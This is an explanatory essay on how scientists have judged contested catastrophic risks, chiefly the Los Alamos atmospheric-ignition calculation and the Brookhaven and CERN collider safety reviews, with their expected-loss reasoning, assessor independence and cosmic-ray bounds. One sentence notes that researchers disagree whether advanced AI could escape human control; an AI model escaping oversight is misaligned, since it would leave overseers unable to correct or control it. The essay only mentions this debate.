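# How scientific communities have handled disputes over low-probability catastrophic risks

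## What these disputes are and what counts as a credible decision

Since the 1940s, scientists have disagreed about whether their own work might cause a catastrophe. Physicists have argued about bombs and particle colliders, biologists about altered viruses and bacteria, and climate scientists about attempts to cool the planet. Most people on both sides thought a disaster unlikely. They disagreed about how unlikely it was, whether the danger existed at all, and who had the right to take the risk for everyone else.

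A tail risk, named for the thin ends of a probability curve, is an outcome with very low probability and very large harm. It is contested when competent specialists disagree about its size or about whether it exists. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth (about one in a hundred million per year) by counting asteroids and craters. No comparable count exists for a new kind of experiment.

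### Why ordinary risk assessment fails

Risk analysts do best with familiar technology. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) points out that they developed their tools for well-defined dangers, such as an accidental explosion or exposure to a particular chemical. A contested tail risk has no accident record like the one that lets insurers price house fires.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg showed how impractical it can be to collect such a record. Suppose engineers calculate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at one in ten million per reactor per year. To check the figure directly, they would have to build something like 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years. They can instead combine the known failure rates of the parts, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor could fail. Weinberg used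 the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that scientists can state clearly but have no practical way to answer.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) observed that the safety argument for a new experiment may depend on knowledge that the experimenters hope to gain from it. For instance, how fast a black hole made in a collider could grow depends on how many dimensions space has, which physicists hoped to find out with the collider's help. He also warned that when a calculated probability is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be far larger.

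The harm would fall mostly on people outside the field. A test pilot knows and accepts the danger, but when an experiment puts the whole planet at risk, almost nobody exposed has agreed to it or even heard of it. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, the physicist Francesco Calogero (2001) raised this problem about a collider in the United States. American institutions would decide whether to run it because American taxpayers had paid for it, but the rest of the world would share the risk without a say.

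The best experts tend to want the work to go ahead because, as Calogero noted, they are often the ones keenest to see the results. Experts without this interest are hard to find in particle physics. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, says that half of the world's particle physicists go there for research. Wanting the results need not make anyone dishonest. Calogero trusted the physicists who had judged colliders safe and thought they had acted in good faith, but he found many of his colleagues more concerned with how a statement would sound in public than with whether it was fully objective.

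### Why a very small probability can still matter

Suppose that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives

The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average over many imagined repetitions. In reality, either everyone dies or, far more likely, nothing happens. The average puts a rare global catastrophe on the same scale as ordinary accidents.

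The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that this comparison is, if anything, too lenient. He assumed, as is common in risk analysis, that people prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, and that losing a thousand lives is at least a thousand times as bad as losing one. If so, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 8,000 people for certain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, also treated the expected loss as a minimum, with or without a further allowance for risk aversion.

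Kent applied the idea to the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance of destroying the Earth over ten years was below two in a hundred million, and had called this limit safe. With six billion people then alive, it allowed an expected loss of up to 120 lives. Kent thought no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called multiplying the probability by the population "absurd". Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but argued that the limit alone could not show it to be negligible.

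The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. For eight billion people, that still means an expected loss of 800 lives. Kent started from British rules on radioactive waste, which allowed a yearly risk of at most one in a million of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard would limit the yearly risk of killing everyone to roughly one in a million billion.

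These sums count only people now alive. Kent also roughly estimated that losing the Earth would mean the loss of about 10<sup>17</sup> lives if future generations were included, though he conceded that including them is controversial. Money is an even worse measure. Johnson's earlier article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) puts the cost of human extinction at $30 quadrillion counting the living and $3.87 septillion counting future years of life. Under the American common law of torts, which awards no damages for death itself, the cost may be zero. Kent preferred to count deaths because the value people place on human life is more widely shared and more strongly held than most other values.

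### The objection that anyone can imagine a disaster

This arithmetic is easy to abuse. If a large enough harm outweighs any small probability, whoever imagines the largest disaster can block any research. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets his way by making an outrageously large promise or threat. Hansson explained that such arguments are always available because almost any action could, through some chain of events, provoke a conflict that ends in war. Johnson saw a dilemma for judges. If they halted every experiment too complicated for a layperson to follow, frivolous objectors could stop whatever science they liked, but if they refused to hear such cases, nobody could challenge what a scientific community had agreed among its own members.

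Calculating expected harm requires both the size of the harm and its probability, and imagining a disaster doesn't establish that it is probable. Hansson proposed two tests for weeding out claims made without any argument for the probability. The first is whether the feared outcome is just as plausible without the work. If it is, it gives no reason to stop this work in particular. The second is whether an opposite effect is equally plausible and equally important. For example, tiny flying robots might start a war, but they might also prevent one by giving each side better intelligence about the other.

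Critics of CERN's Large Hadron Collider pointed to current theory, which suggested that the machine's novel features might allow it to produce black holes. Their claim included a mechanism that physicists could examine step by step. As Johnson pointed out, this was a different kind of claim from the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed's joke that there was a minuscule probability the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up". Quantum mechanics allows a minuscule probability of dragons from a toaster as well, so the joke has no bearing on colliders in particular.

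A claim can pass both of Hansson's checks and still have no agreed probability. Price argues that people should still take such a claim seriously. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the danger. This sets a low bar for investigating a risk. Stopping the work is a separate decision that has its own drawbacks and needs a stronger argument. Kent accepted that stricter standards might delay or rule out some experiments, but he thought that more research before the Brookhaven collider started could have greatly lowered the upper bound on its risk.

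### The disputes

At Los Alamos in the 1940s, physicists building the first atomic bomb asked whether it might set off a reaction that would burn the atmosphere or the oceans. Their calculations convinced them that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly later put the chance at slightly under three in a million, but his colleague Hans Bethe thought Compton had made up the figure.

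In the 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that harmless microbes might acquire genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance. Biologists argued over precautions, first with one another and then with residents of university towns.

Particle colliders became a public worry in 1999. Critics asked whether the Brookhaven machine, and later CERN's, might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratories' physicists ruled this out, but a few outside physicists and lawyers criticized their reasoning.

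Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Many virologists defended such work as preparation for a pandemic, but other virologists and many epidemiologists feared that an escaped pathogen would start one.

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. The dispute over small outdoor trials is mostly about what they might lead to. According to Herzog and Parson (2016) in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, supporters say governments need research to decide wisely, while opponents say research encourages use of the technology, which could do more harm than climate change.

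A few astronomers have sent radio messages to other stars, and others have urged them to stop because the messages might reveal the Earth to a hostile civilisation. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet built, would be made from mirror images of the molecules found in all known organisms. In 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had hoped to make such cells, warned that immune systems might fail to recognise them. Other researchers worry that broad limits on this work would block useful chemistry.

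AI researchers, too, disagree about whether systems that match or exceed human abilities could escape human control. Price found major figures on both sides.

### The procedures

Scientists and governments have handled these disputes in seven main ways, often combining several of them.

- In-house review: the organisation that plans the work assesses the risk itself, as the bomb's designers did.
- Appointed panel: the head of the organisation, or a funder, chooses specialists to report. Brookhaven's director picked four physicists.
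- Outside assessment: people with no stake in the work examine it. Calogero also wanted a "red team" whose task would be to make the best scientific case that an experiment is dangerous.
- Moratorium: researchers or governments pause a defined kind of work. Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria from science and diplomacy, and found that some serve to manage a risk, while others mark a conflict of principle or help the parties to bargain.
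- Standing review board: a permanent body examines each proposal before the work starts. Weinberg described how American boards license nuclear reactors this way, at hearings where opponents can question the applicant.
- Public consultation: citizens take part in setting the rules. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a local board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public meetings on recombinant DNA twice a week through the autumn of 1976.
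- Voluntary protocol: members of a field adopt written rules that have no legal force. Self-restraint of this general kind is rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six cases that somewhat resemble AI development, and notes that governments usually step in afterwards.

### Five tests of a credible decision

A decision is credible when people who had no part in it, including those who would suffer the harm, have good reason to rely on it. The five tests below turn that idea into questions with checkable answers. Their nearest precedent is *The Black Hole Case*, in which Johnson advised judges who cannot settle the physics to look at how the physicists reached their view. Johnson would have them ask whether the theory is new or unsettled, whether the work might contain mistakes, and whether group habits or self-interest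 might have swayed the scientists.

1. Were the assessors independent? An independent assessor neither gains nor loses if the work goes ahead. Employment is the plainest tie, but a promised post or a career spent in the same small field also matters.

2. Could outsiders check the reasons? They need the assumptions, the data and the steps of the argument, and a conclusion definite enough to be wrong. Johnson would trust a short argument over a long one, because every extra judgement leaves room for bias.

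3. Did the decision-makers answer dissent? The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on its booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. A NASA official said that he was appalled, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. By the engineers' account, which Price retells, they met pressure rather than a refutation.

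4. Did those able to act comply? In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused at first, though several journals later held papers back. As Issues in Science and Technology recounts, Soviet physicists then noticed the gap in the journals and took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious prospect. An agreement among some of the people able to act may alert the others.

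5. Did the decision survive later evidence? An American judge rejected lie-detector evidence in 1922. A government review in 1983 found little scientific support for the device, and a National Academies report in 2003 helped to keep it out of courtrooms. A conclusion can also outlast its reasons: physicists went on calling colliders safe while they replaced one argument for it with another.

A decision can be right without being credible. Bethe considered the Los Alamos analysis definitive, and the bomb did not ignite the atmosphere. But people working on the bomb wrote the analysis in wartime secrecy, so the public, whose lives were at stake, could not examine their reasoning.

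### Why the absence of a disaster proves little

The results of these decisions are a poor test of their credibility, because a record without accidents rules out only relatively large risks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for this problem. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, its true probability could still be as high as 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The 3 arises because the chance of *n* operations without the complication, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A surgeon with 300 such operations can therefore exclude only a risk above one in a hundred. Experimenters would need three million uneventful runs to exclude a one-in-a-million risk.

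Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about one in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79 per cent, so the clean record was very little evidence for the managers' figure. The seals had also been damaged on earlier flights, and officials took the safe landings as evidence that the damage did not matter. In his appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

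Operating experience makes it easier to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* gives the example of the world's light-water reactors, which had completed 1,500 reactor-years without a core melt since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. If the true rate had been one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a run would have been only 22 per cent, and further years without a melt would make that rate harder to believe. An experiment that people perform only once builds up no such record. Nor can anyone learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors, because everyone able to consult the record lives in a world where it has not happened.

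Bad luck can mislead in the same way. A careful and independent panel might have good reasons to put a risk at one in a million, and the disaster might still happen. Later evidence therefore bears on a decision mainly when researchers learn something new about how the harm could occur, and another year without a disaster adds very little.

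## Choosing who assesses the risk

Because a safe outcome is only weak evidence that a risk assessment was right, outsiders have to judge the assessment largely by who made it and who checked it. At Los Alamos, the bomb's designers assessed the danger themselves, in secret. Brookhaven's director chose a panel of four physicists, and CERN had a group of its own staff report to a second committee. Outsiders could examine far more of the reasoning at Brookhaven and CERN than at Los Alamos, but in all three cases the organisation that wanted to go ahead picked the assessors.

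### Los Alamos: the designers judge their own bomb

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, met with about eight physicists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but its heat might also make light nuclei in the air, such as nitrogen, fuse and release more energy. If fusion in each patch of air could set off fusion in the next, the reaction would spread around the world.

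Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe worked on the problem. He recalled in an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and that Teller and Oppenheimer had soon agreed. Teller later asked Emil Konopinski to analyze the problem more thoroughly. In 1946, the year after the first test, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report that stayed secret until 1979.

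As Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain, the calculation compares two rates. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), mostly as the motion of the fragments. The fragments heat the nuclei around them, the nuclei heat the electrons, and the electrons give off the energy as X-rays. Air lets these X-rays through, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

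safety factor = energy lost by radiation per second ÷ energy released by fusion per second

Burning can spread only if the safety factor falls below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic version, they counted every collision between two nuclei as a reaction and ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). A real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees.

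The three physicists admitted that their argument was complicated and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that experiments would be necessary. According to Wiescher and Langanke, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee made the measurements in the early 1950s, after the first bombs had exploded. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements were needed. Nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the report's conclusion still held.

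It is harder to establish how large a risk the project's leaders believed they were taking. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. By her account, he had set a limit on the acceptable chance of destroying the Earth and let the project continue when the calculated chance came out slightly lower. That limit is the three in a million linked with Compton's name, though Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller. The 1946 report gives only a ratio of energies, not a probability. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the air. He had put it less strongly soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

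Bethe also said that Compton had never seen his calculation or Konopinski's better one. If so, the man Buck credited with the decision had not read the evidence for it. Bethe had done the calculations, and at the first test he worried only that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped to design, would fail. James Conant, a chemist who helped to oversee the project from Washington, had not done them. When he saw the enormous white flash, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

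At least one outsider objected early in 1946, before a planned underwater test. Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak", and he feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

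Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously when another team might have dismissed it. He criticizes the secrecy, and also objects that people building a weapon for their own country in wartime had a strong motive to believe they could test it safely. He suggests that the project could have kept its secrecy and still set up a red team like the one Calogero wanted for colliders, or asked a separate group of physicists to check whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons.

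Ord also doubts that such able people could safely go unchecked. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield five megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in its fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent much longer on that calculation than on the earlier one about igniting the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then.

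### Brookhaven: the director picks a panel

The dispute over Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who was worried that the new machine might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist then at Princeton, replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that a collider might make strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible" either, but Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that his reply gave journalists a second doomsday scenario.

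By the end of the month, Brookhaven's director had asked for a report from Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. They knew the subject as well as anyone, largely because they had made their careers in it. Busza led PHOBOS, one of the four experiments about to start at RHIC. Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator, and Jaffe had helped develop the theory of the matter that strangelets would be made of. Wilczek's own letter had set off the alarm that the four were asked to assess.

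The panel of four physicists finished within about two months. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* called the dangers "firmly excluded" by well-established physical laws and saw no reason to delay the start. They published the whole argument, with its assumptions and estimates, in a physics journal. This was a large improvement on Los Alamos because outsiders could check the reasoning. Kent later found mathematical errors in it that had made the risk look smaller.

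Three theorists at CERN wrote a separate assessment at about the same time and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. CERN competed with Brookhaven, and Johnson's later article *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that it could have gained from a delay at RHIC. But a rival laboratory can have as much to lose from a finding of danger as the laboratory under review. CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own, at 28 times RHIC's energy, and its theorists would have put that programme in doubt if they had found that strangelets were a real danger.

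### CERN: staff report to a second committee

By 2007 reporters and members of the public were asking the same questions about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). CERN had presented the members of an earlier safety panel, which reported in 2003, as independent, but it made no such claim for the new panel, the LHC Safety Assessment Group. All five members came from CERN's own theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had written the long technical paper the group relied on with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Giddings had no post at CERN while he worked on the paper, but CERN had already granted him a visiting position, which he held in 2009.

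Mangano told a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Particle physicists had reason to worry, because the United States Congress had cancelled an even larger collider in Texas after construction had begun. According to *The Black Hole Case*, no other cancellation has left a deeper scar on the profession.

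In May 2008 the safety group's report went to CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the governing council on the merit of experiments. Five people signed the committee's verdict. None of them had written the report, but as a group they were not independent of the LHC. Peter Braun-Munzinger helped to lead ALICE, the LHC experiment on heavy-ion collisions, and Matteo Cavalli-Sforza worked on ATLAS, another large LHC detector. The other three were Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner, both particle theorists, and Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate whose reputation hardly depended on the LHC.

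The reviewers' conclusions are better evidence of their reliability than the positions they held. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. CERN's safety group changed this to "no conceivable danger", and its policy committee then said the evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger. Johnson noticed that the committee had also misdescribed the argument by citing the Sun as evidence, when the technical paper relied on a few very dense stars. Reviewers should catch overstatement, but here each round of review added more. CERN released the papers only after the committee had approved them, so outsiders could not object before the wording was final.

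CERN's physicists answered later critics selectively. In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga posted a paper with two objections. Giddings and Mangano replied to one within 19 days but had not replied to the other by November 2009. CERN never formally answered Otto Rössler, an earlier and less orthodox critic. It asked a physicist at a German institute to comment on his argument, and put the comments on its environmental web pages instead of with the safety documents.

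| | Los Alamos, 1942–46 | Brookhaven, 1999 | CERN, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed them | The bomb project's leaders | The laboratory's director | CERN's management |
| Who sat | Bethe, then Konopinski, Marvin and Teller | Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek | Five CERN theorists |
| What stake they had | They were building the bomb | Careers in the field; one led a RHIC experiment | They worked for the laboratory |
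| What came out | A secret report, released in 1979 | The full report | The full report and technical paper, after internal approval |
| Who checked | Colleagues; experimenters in the 1950s | No appointed reviewer; CERN theorists reported separately | Five members of CERN's policy committee |

### Taking a collider to court

People who distrusted CERN's assessors had almost no recourse except the courts. In 2008 a Swiss court dismissed a suit against CERN because its treaty with Switzerland gives it legal immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request to halt the LHC in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. In Germany a woman sued to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power. She lost, and the Federal Constitutional Court turned down her complaint in 2010.

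Wagner, the reader whose letter had started the RHIC dispute, sued over the LHC in Hawaii with a co-plaintiff, Luis Sancho. They relied on an American law that requires the federal government to study the environmental effects of its major actions. Even a win would only have paused American involvement while officials wrote such a study. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, ruling that the United States had too small a part in the LHC to give her court authority over it. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in politics. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

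None of these courts ruled on the physics. American judges can stop dangerous work before anyone gets hurt, and *The Black Hole Case* describes a close precedent from 1946. A Kentucky coal company's digging might have sent a landslide onto a railway. Similar numbers of experts testified on each side, and the trial judge refused to stop the work because a fatal slide would require an unlikely coincidence. The appeal judges overruled him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

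A judge who followed that principle would still have to decide which dangers to take seriously. Under one American test for a temporary ban, the plaintiff has to raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply in favour of a ban. The possible loss of the Earth easily meets the hardship requirement. Whether the questions are serious depends on the physics, and a judge might have to hear the case ten days after it began. John Ellis, a member of CERN's safety group, seemed to doubt that even well-educated physicists in other fields could follow Giddings and Mangano's paper.

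Judges normally turn to expert witnesses. Johnson saw that in this dispute nearly every expert either depended on particle physics for a living or feared for his life, so a judge could not settle it by discounting the biased side. The Supreme Court has also told judges to ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but the critics' theory could be tested directly only by running the collider, which they feared might destroy the Earth.

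### A board of outsiders, and who could sit on it

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American appeal judge Richard Posner weighed the costs and benefits of RHIC and concluded that it was probably not worth the risk. He proposed a federal board that would review research projects in certain fields before they started and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. The laboratory would then no longer choose its own assessors. A permanent board's members would also be appointed before a dispute began, so it would be harder to pick them for the answer they were likely to give. Ellis told an audience at CERN that he found Posner "really worrying".

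Physicists replied that outsiders cannot follow the argument. Brian Cox, a particle physicist who defended the LHC, conceded that his field's language is opaque but thought that "there does come a time when it is worth accepting the views of experts". A board of lawyers and economists would certainly need advice, which would bring back the problem of experts with ties to the field. Such ties extend even to a history of these scares. In the acknowledgements of *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the nuclear physicist Joseph Kapusta thanks the US Department of Energy, which funds Brookhaven, for supporting his research for all but one year of his career.

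But a physicist can understand the calculations without needing the machine for their own work. Kent worked on the foundations of quantum theory, Calogero was a mathematical physicist, and Plaga had left astrophysics for a job in the German civil service. All three followed the safety arguments closely enough to criticise them in detail, and none sat on a panel. Bridgman's letter suggests there is a limit to how far from the field a useful assessor can be. He could see that the bomb's designers were arguing badly for the right to take a risk, but he could not check their numbers.

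The best assessors come from neighbouring fields, and someone other than the laboratory has to choose and pay them. Specialists who work on the machine can still explain the physics and answer questions, as long as they do not also make the final assessment. The American government later partly adopted this approach for pathogen research when it hired an outside contractor to estimate the risks.

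## Using nature's own collisions to bound the risk from particle colliders

Anyone with enough physics can check the arguments that the collider panels published, regardless of who chose the panels. Most of these arguments start from the fact that cosmic rays, which are mostly fast atomic nuclei from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers should be able to see the damage. A limit on risk based on a natural record like this is called an observational bound. Much of the technical dispute has been about how closely the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones, because the strength of the bound depends on that resemblance.

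### Three feared mechanisms

Ordinary gravity is far too weak for a collider to make a black hole. The Brookhaven panel's *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that even if all the energy of a collision were squeezed into the smallest space it could occupy, it would fall short of making one by a factor of 10<sup>22</sup>. In some theories, however, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity becomes strong at very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect them to vanish within about 10<sup>-27</sup> seconds by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s but nobody has yet observed from a black hole. The fear is that one might not vanish, and would settle inside the Earth and swallow the matter around it.

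Strangelets would form from quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds, "up" and "down". In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter with a large share of a third kind, "strange" quarks, might be more stable. A lump of it with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, which is positive, and absorb it. The lump would then be positive, but it could capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. The Brookhaven panel knew of nothing certain to stop this growth. A lump that was most stable with a positive charge would be harmless, because electrons would surround it as they surround the nucleus of an ordinary atom.

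The third fear comes from speculation among physicists that the vacuum is not in its lowest-energy state. If so, a violent enough collision might move a tiny region into a lower-energy state, and that region would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### Counting the collisions

When a cosmic ray hits a stationary particle, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Two beams that meet head-on waste almost none. To match the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV (14 trillion electronvolts), a cosmic-ray proton that hits a proton at rest therefore needs much more:

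(14 TeV)<sup>2</sup> ÷ (2 × 0.00094 TeV, the energy of a proton at rest) ≈ 100,000 TeV, or 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated how many cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC's collisions have struck the Earth. About 250,000 hit it every second, far fewer than the billion collisions a second that the LHC's designers expected in each of its two largest detectors. But over the Earth's 4.5 billion years, more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> such cosmic rays have struck it, while each detector was due to record about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in all. The Earth has therefore already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10<sup>31</sup>.

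The Earth's survival alone puts only a weak limit on the risk. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of 100,000 collider programmes on Earth without a catastrophe. By the statistical rule of three, this excludes, with 95% confidence, only a risk above three in 100,000 per programme. With eight billion people alive, that still allows an expected loss of up to 240,000 lives. The Sun's survival lowers this limit to 24 lives, and it becomes negligible only when other stars are included.

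A vacuum bubble would spread, so every cosmic-ray collision close enough for its effects to have reached the Earth by now counts as a test. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many there had been. Brookhaven's panel updated their figure to about 10<sup>47</sup> collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. RHIC would make about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years, and dividing that by the number of natural collisions gives a risk below 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup>. RHIC collides gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and allowing for this raises the limit to 2 × 10<sup>-26</sup>.

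These figures do not account for the fact that a disaster without survivors leaves no record. *Probing the Improbable* reports that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap and fixed the argument when RHIC had been running for five years.

### Strangelets and the evidence of the Moon

The Brookhaven panel took strangelets most seriously. For one to be dangerous, four things would all have to be true:

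1. Strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure. Searches have found no sign of any.
2. Small lumps of it last long enough to do harm. A collision could only make small ones, and surface effects tend to break these up.
3. A collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump. The collision is far too hot for one to form easily, and physicists compare the task to making an ice cube in a furnace.
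4. The stable form has a negative charge. Strange quarks are heavier than the others, so a lump should contain fewer of them, which would make it positive.

The panel estimated the third from experiments at lower energies. Each extra proton or neutron that sticks to a growing clump makes the clump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it about five times rarer. A dangerous strangelet the size of a small nucleus might need 18 more particles than the commonest clump, and 22 strange quarks:

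(1/50)<sup>18</sup> × (1/5)<sup>22</sup> ≈ 1/10<sup>46</sup>

At one strangelet per 10<sup>46</sup> collisions, RHIC would have about a 2 × 10<sup>-35</sup> chance of making one in its lifetime. This estimate is a long extrapolation from a model of how ordinary nuclei form, and the panel also wanted evidence that did not depend on it.

The panel that reviewed the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) found natural collisions to compare with the collider's on the Moon. Unlike Earth, the Moon has no air to shield its surface from cosmic rays, and its soil contains plenty of iron. Fast iron nuclei hit iron there about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> times a second, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. However, a strangelet (a small lump of strange matter) made this way would be moving, and collisions in the soil would probably tear it apart before it stopped. The panel allowed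 for this by dividing its collision counts by a million. The remaining limits on the risk depend heavily on which collisions count as a fair comparison with RHIC.

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Upper limit on the chance of a disaster over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 10<sup>28</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10<sup>23</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
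| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 (no limit at all) |

The panel relied on the first row because it expected strangelets to form more readily at low energies and thought iron was nearly as good a test as gold. These judgements about physics are sensible, but the Moon's survival does not establish them. Using RHIC's own energy and accepting iron gives a limit of one in 100,000, which in 1999 meant an expected loss of up to 60,000 lives.

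The three CERN theorists who assessed RHIC separately considered cosmic-ray collisions in interstellar space. Two cosmic rays that meet there can cancel each other's motion and leave a strangelet almost at rest. It would drift until a newly forming star swept it up, and would then convert the star in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. The theorists used this rate to derive the limit of two in a hundred million that Kent criticised. Brookhaven's panel thought them too cautious and put the limit nearer 10<sup>-21</sup> by counting iron nuclei and collisions at lower energies.

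This argument has a gap as well. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest at RHIC and start growing, but the same kind of strangelet made in space would leave no trace in the sky if it decayed before a star could form. The panel thanked two critics, Kent and Wagner, for corresponding with them about this possibility. The panel called such worst cases contrived, but conceded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that they left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", and ultimately relied on theory.

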